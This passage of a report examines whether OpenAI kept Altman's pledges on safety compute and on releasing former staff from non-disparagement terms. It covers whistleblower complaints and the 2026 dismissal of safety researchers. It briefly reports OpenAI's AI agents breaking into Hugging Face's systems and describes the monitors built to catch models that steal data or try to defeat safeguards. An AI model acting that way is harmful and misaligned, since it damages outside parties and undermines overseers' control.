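The clarified version is the stronger criticism because the sentence about many teams does not refute it. OpenAI could answer it by naming the other teams that worked on superintelligence alignment in 2023 and 2024 and saying how much compute they used, but Kwon did neither. In the letter that the US Senate published, the senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge, so his "yes" meant he did not have to give a number.

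OpenAI's priorities had also changed by then. After Leike resigned in May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement about the company's approach to safety. In Kahn's reading, it put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. This may have been a sensible change, and OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". But a company that changes what a commitment covers should say so, and Altman's post presented the new commitment as the old one.

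### Figures since the post

OpenAI does not seem to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety, in 2025 or since. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a different 20% figure, which concerns the monitoring of its own models. The company expanded this monitoring after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning, and can alert staff. OpenAI estimated that this uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run those models.

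This does not show that OpenAI fulfilled the pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work used a quarter of the total, for instance, the monitoring would use about 5% of the total.

Still, the monitoring is spending on safety, and some of it is closer to the original purpose than a filter on ChatGPT would be. The investigators look for models that steal data or try to defeat safeguards, which is the kind of behaviour Leike was worried about. OpenAI also wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure computing environments ahead of other research. If so, that work had higher priority for computing resources in 2026 than the Superalignment team had in 2024.

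Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave an unusually detailed account of the company's research. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to models of that class for certain kinds of training fell by a further 59.2% in a week, and most of the freed capacity went to other models. Since OpenAI can track its chips this closely, it could presumably estimate how many are used for safety work, but the account doesn't include that figure.

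The estimate would require deciding how to classify compute that serves both safety and capabilities. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also do safety and alignment research. In 2023, Leike told Filan that much of alignment research looks like ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments and reading the results. The compute that trains an automated researcher could count as safety, capabilities, or some of each. A generous method could bring OpenAI to 20% and a strict one might leave it far short, which is a good reason to publish the method along with the number.

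The original four years end in July 2027. Until then OpenAI can say it still has time, at least if the pledge allows it to leave most of the computing to the last year. The growth of its compute has also made the old target much easier to meet. In the invented example, OpenAI could use 1, 2 and 2 units in the first three years and still reach the smallest total by devoting 1.5% of its capacity to superintelligence alignment in the fourth. Altman's version has no such deadline. If he meant a fifth of what OpenAI has now, the company should be able to report its progress at any time, and it has not done so.

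## The statement that non-disparagement terms had been voided

Altman's statement about staff is easier to check than his statement about compute, because outsiders can ask former employees whether OpenAI released them from their contracts but cannot count its chips. Most of the former employees who had promised not to criticise OpenAI do seem to have been released. But Altman's stated purpose was that staff should be able to raise concerns and "feel comfortable doing so", and other terms and other fears also kept people quiet.

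### How the exit agreements worked

New employees at OpenAI signed paperwork that required them, if they left, to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually a routine waiver of legal claims against the employer, but OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

By the time employees saw that promise, they had equity at stake. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described it as "likely worth millions of dollars" per person, in a passage that Willison reproduced. Employees could lose it by refusing to sign, or by signing and then criticising OpenAI.

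*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a clause requiring the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

Because of this secrecy, the public could not rule out that people assessing OpenAI's models for a government had promised never to criticise the company. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements. Its list of former staff included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AISI, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AISI, though it did not establish that either had signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought the post overstated the problem because most of these jobs did not involve criticising companies.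 He still called OpenAI's use of the agreements "highly inappropriate".

### What Altman said he had known

Piper revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

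On 22 May Piper published company documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that he was among those who signed the provisions for taking back equity. Kwon had signed them too. Gizmodo also reported that some departing employees had just a week to decide whether to give up their equity or their freedom to criticise the company.

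In a message that Hasnain quotes from Vox's story, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". Yet Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but not that he had read it, since chief executives sign many documents prepared by lawyers. Kwon's position is weaker because the condition in his letter was hard to miss. He himself said that people at OpenAI had known of the problem for about a month before Vox's story. They may have been working on a fix, but the company did not send its message releasing former staff until after the story ran.

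Nobody seems to have contradicted OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled vested equity. Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April, comes closest. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reports that he refused to sign and said he had lost a good deal of money as a result. OpenAI later told former staff that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed, so he presumably kept his. But he had refused expecting to lose it, and others presumably signed to avoid the same loss. OpenAI's claim is therefore a weak defence, because the provision could silence people without ever being used.

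### Who was released

Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the agreements at a meeting on 22 May. The next day the company confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard exit contract, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. It also told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

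The remainder had mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI announced this exception in May, in a statement quoted by Quartz, and Kwon repeated it to the senators in July, as NDTV reported. Piper, commenting on the LessWrong post, said it covered Sutskever and thought it probably also covered the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that it applied to them and perhaps a handful of other senior people. The exception is therefore narrow, but it covers some of the people best placed to criticise OpenAI. The company could have released them from their promises while still keeping its own promise not to criticise them.

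The evidence that everyone else was released is fairly good. When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release, and the post included a suspicion that OpenAI had not written to everybody. Piper disagreed. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but could get a release by writing to OpenAI's human resources department.

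Some releases were incomplete. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email lifting only the bans on criticizing the company and recruiting its staff. The secrecy clause still applied, so this person could not safely say that OpenAI had released them, because that would reveal that there had been an agreement. They asked for permission to talk about it, and OpenAI agreed. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, which would help explain why so few people had come forward.

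Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, received a similar partial release. She pointed out that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an email unclear. OpenAI also told her that it "does not intend to enforce" similar provisions in other documents she had signed, a weaker assurance than "voided", the word Altman used in August. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had sent a further message in July and updated its documents, which may have settled the matter. Either way, OpenAI would find it very hard to sue a former employee after telling the Senate and the public that the terms were void.

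### What "voided" left open

Altman's statement covered the ban on criticism and the right to cancel equity. Other terms could also discourage a critic.

| Term | Effect on a critic | OpenAI's position by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause | Breach of contract for criticising OpenAI | Void, unless mutual |
| Right to cancel vested equity | Loss of the equity | Void |
| Control over tender offers | Equity that the critic cannot sell | No direct answer to the senators |
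| Confidentiality agreement | Breach of contract for revealing internal information | Still in force, but staff may report to government agencies |

The senators had reason to ask about tender offers, a question Kwon had sidestepped. According to Neowin, the leaked documents gave the company broad power to block former employees from reselling their equity. Barnes wrote that chances to sell came only occasionally, and that OpenAI had not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague. OpenAI had reportedly given staff some assurance that former employees could take part in sales. If so, it could easily have told the senators, and its silence left former staff with a reason to be careful.

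Confidentiality terms probably matter more than non-disparagement terms. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public information, while a confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal what they learned inside the company, whether or not it is critical. Barnes observed that criticism based on what an employee saw at work would normally breach confidentiality anyway. Releasing her from the non-disparagement clause therefore let her comment on OpenAI's public conduct, but not disclose a safety problem she had seen there. Kokotajlo, who never signed the exit agreement, was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

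Companies have good reasons for confidentiality terms, and AI developers have better ones than most, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a dangerous model. But a warning about an unreleased model will nearly always involve confidential information, so it matters a great deal whether staff can take that information to a regulator.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

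The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's contracts hindered people from reporting to the agency. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, argued that the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that protects people who report to the SEC. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) also raised a possible breach of obstruction of justice laws.

Warren and Trahan quote four allegations from the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC of 1 July 2024:

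- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

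Only one of these concerns non-disparagement. OpenAI could void every such clause and still have contracts that required employees to get permission before talking to a regulator. Its spokespeople replied that company policy protected reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the employee handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted.

In a letter sent on the day of Altman's post, Senator Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If the contracts did require consent, the company's records of these requests would show how the rule worked in practice. He wanted answers by 15 August.

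Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August. They asked for the May and July messages to staff and the updated documents, which would have let them check Altman's claim against the wording. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used the line.

OpenAI's replies to these letters do not appear to be public, and neither does any decision by the SEC on the complaint. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that Kohn had already told the Washington Post in July that the five senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. He wanted OpenAI to show that it welcomed oversight. Kohn was not neutral, since he was the complainants' lawyer, but Hilton, who gave OpenAI credit for the change, had a similar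 worry. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that Hilton wrote in June that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosures.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal rules for whistleblowers, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), and in January 2026 it published a much fuller version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The 2026 version addresses part of the SEC complaint. Under it, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including the SEC and Congress, and need not tell OpenAI first. It also prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague.

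The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish such rules, called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also explains that it had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders, so the group was partly judging the response to its own advice.

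Under the policy, an "outside authority" must be a public body, a limit that became important later that year. Telling anyone else without authorisation counts as misconduct, as does using communication channels that OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its summary that the policy distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing them. A researcher can take a safety concern to Congress without permission, but needs the company's approval to share confidential details with a nonprofit that may understand them better.

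### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

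The three dispute this. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

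On 8 October they published a joint letter denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to the press or acted improperly with METR. They wrote that "terminations such as ours" were making OpenAI's culture less open, and feared that the company might use the case to restrict outside auditors.

Another explanation came out later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this in its coverage of a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. The lawmakers asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information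 to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Disappearing messages make it hard to establish what someone disclosed, and a company with models as dangerous as Astra has reason to be strict. It may also have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary security rule or used one to remove awkward colleagues. Its remaining staff may not know either, and some could reasonably decide to avoid outside safety groups altogether, even if every dismissal was justified.

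The House letter gives a separate reason to doubt that Altman's purpose was met. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is right, staff were able to raise a serious concern, but it did not change the company's plans.

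None of this shows that OpenAI brought back the terms it had voided. The company accused the three of mishandling information while they worked there, not of criticising it after they left. They then criticised OpenAI publicly, under their own names, within about a week of the first reports. Under the old exit agreement, they could have lost their vested equity for doing so.
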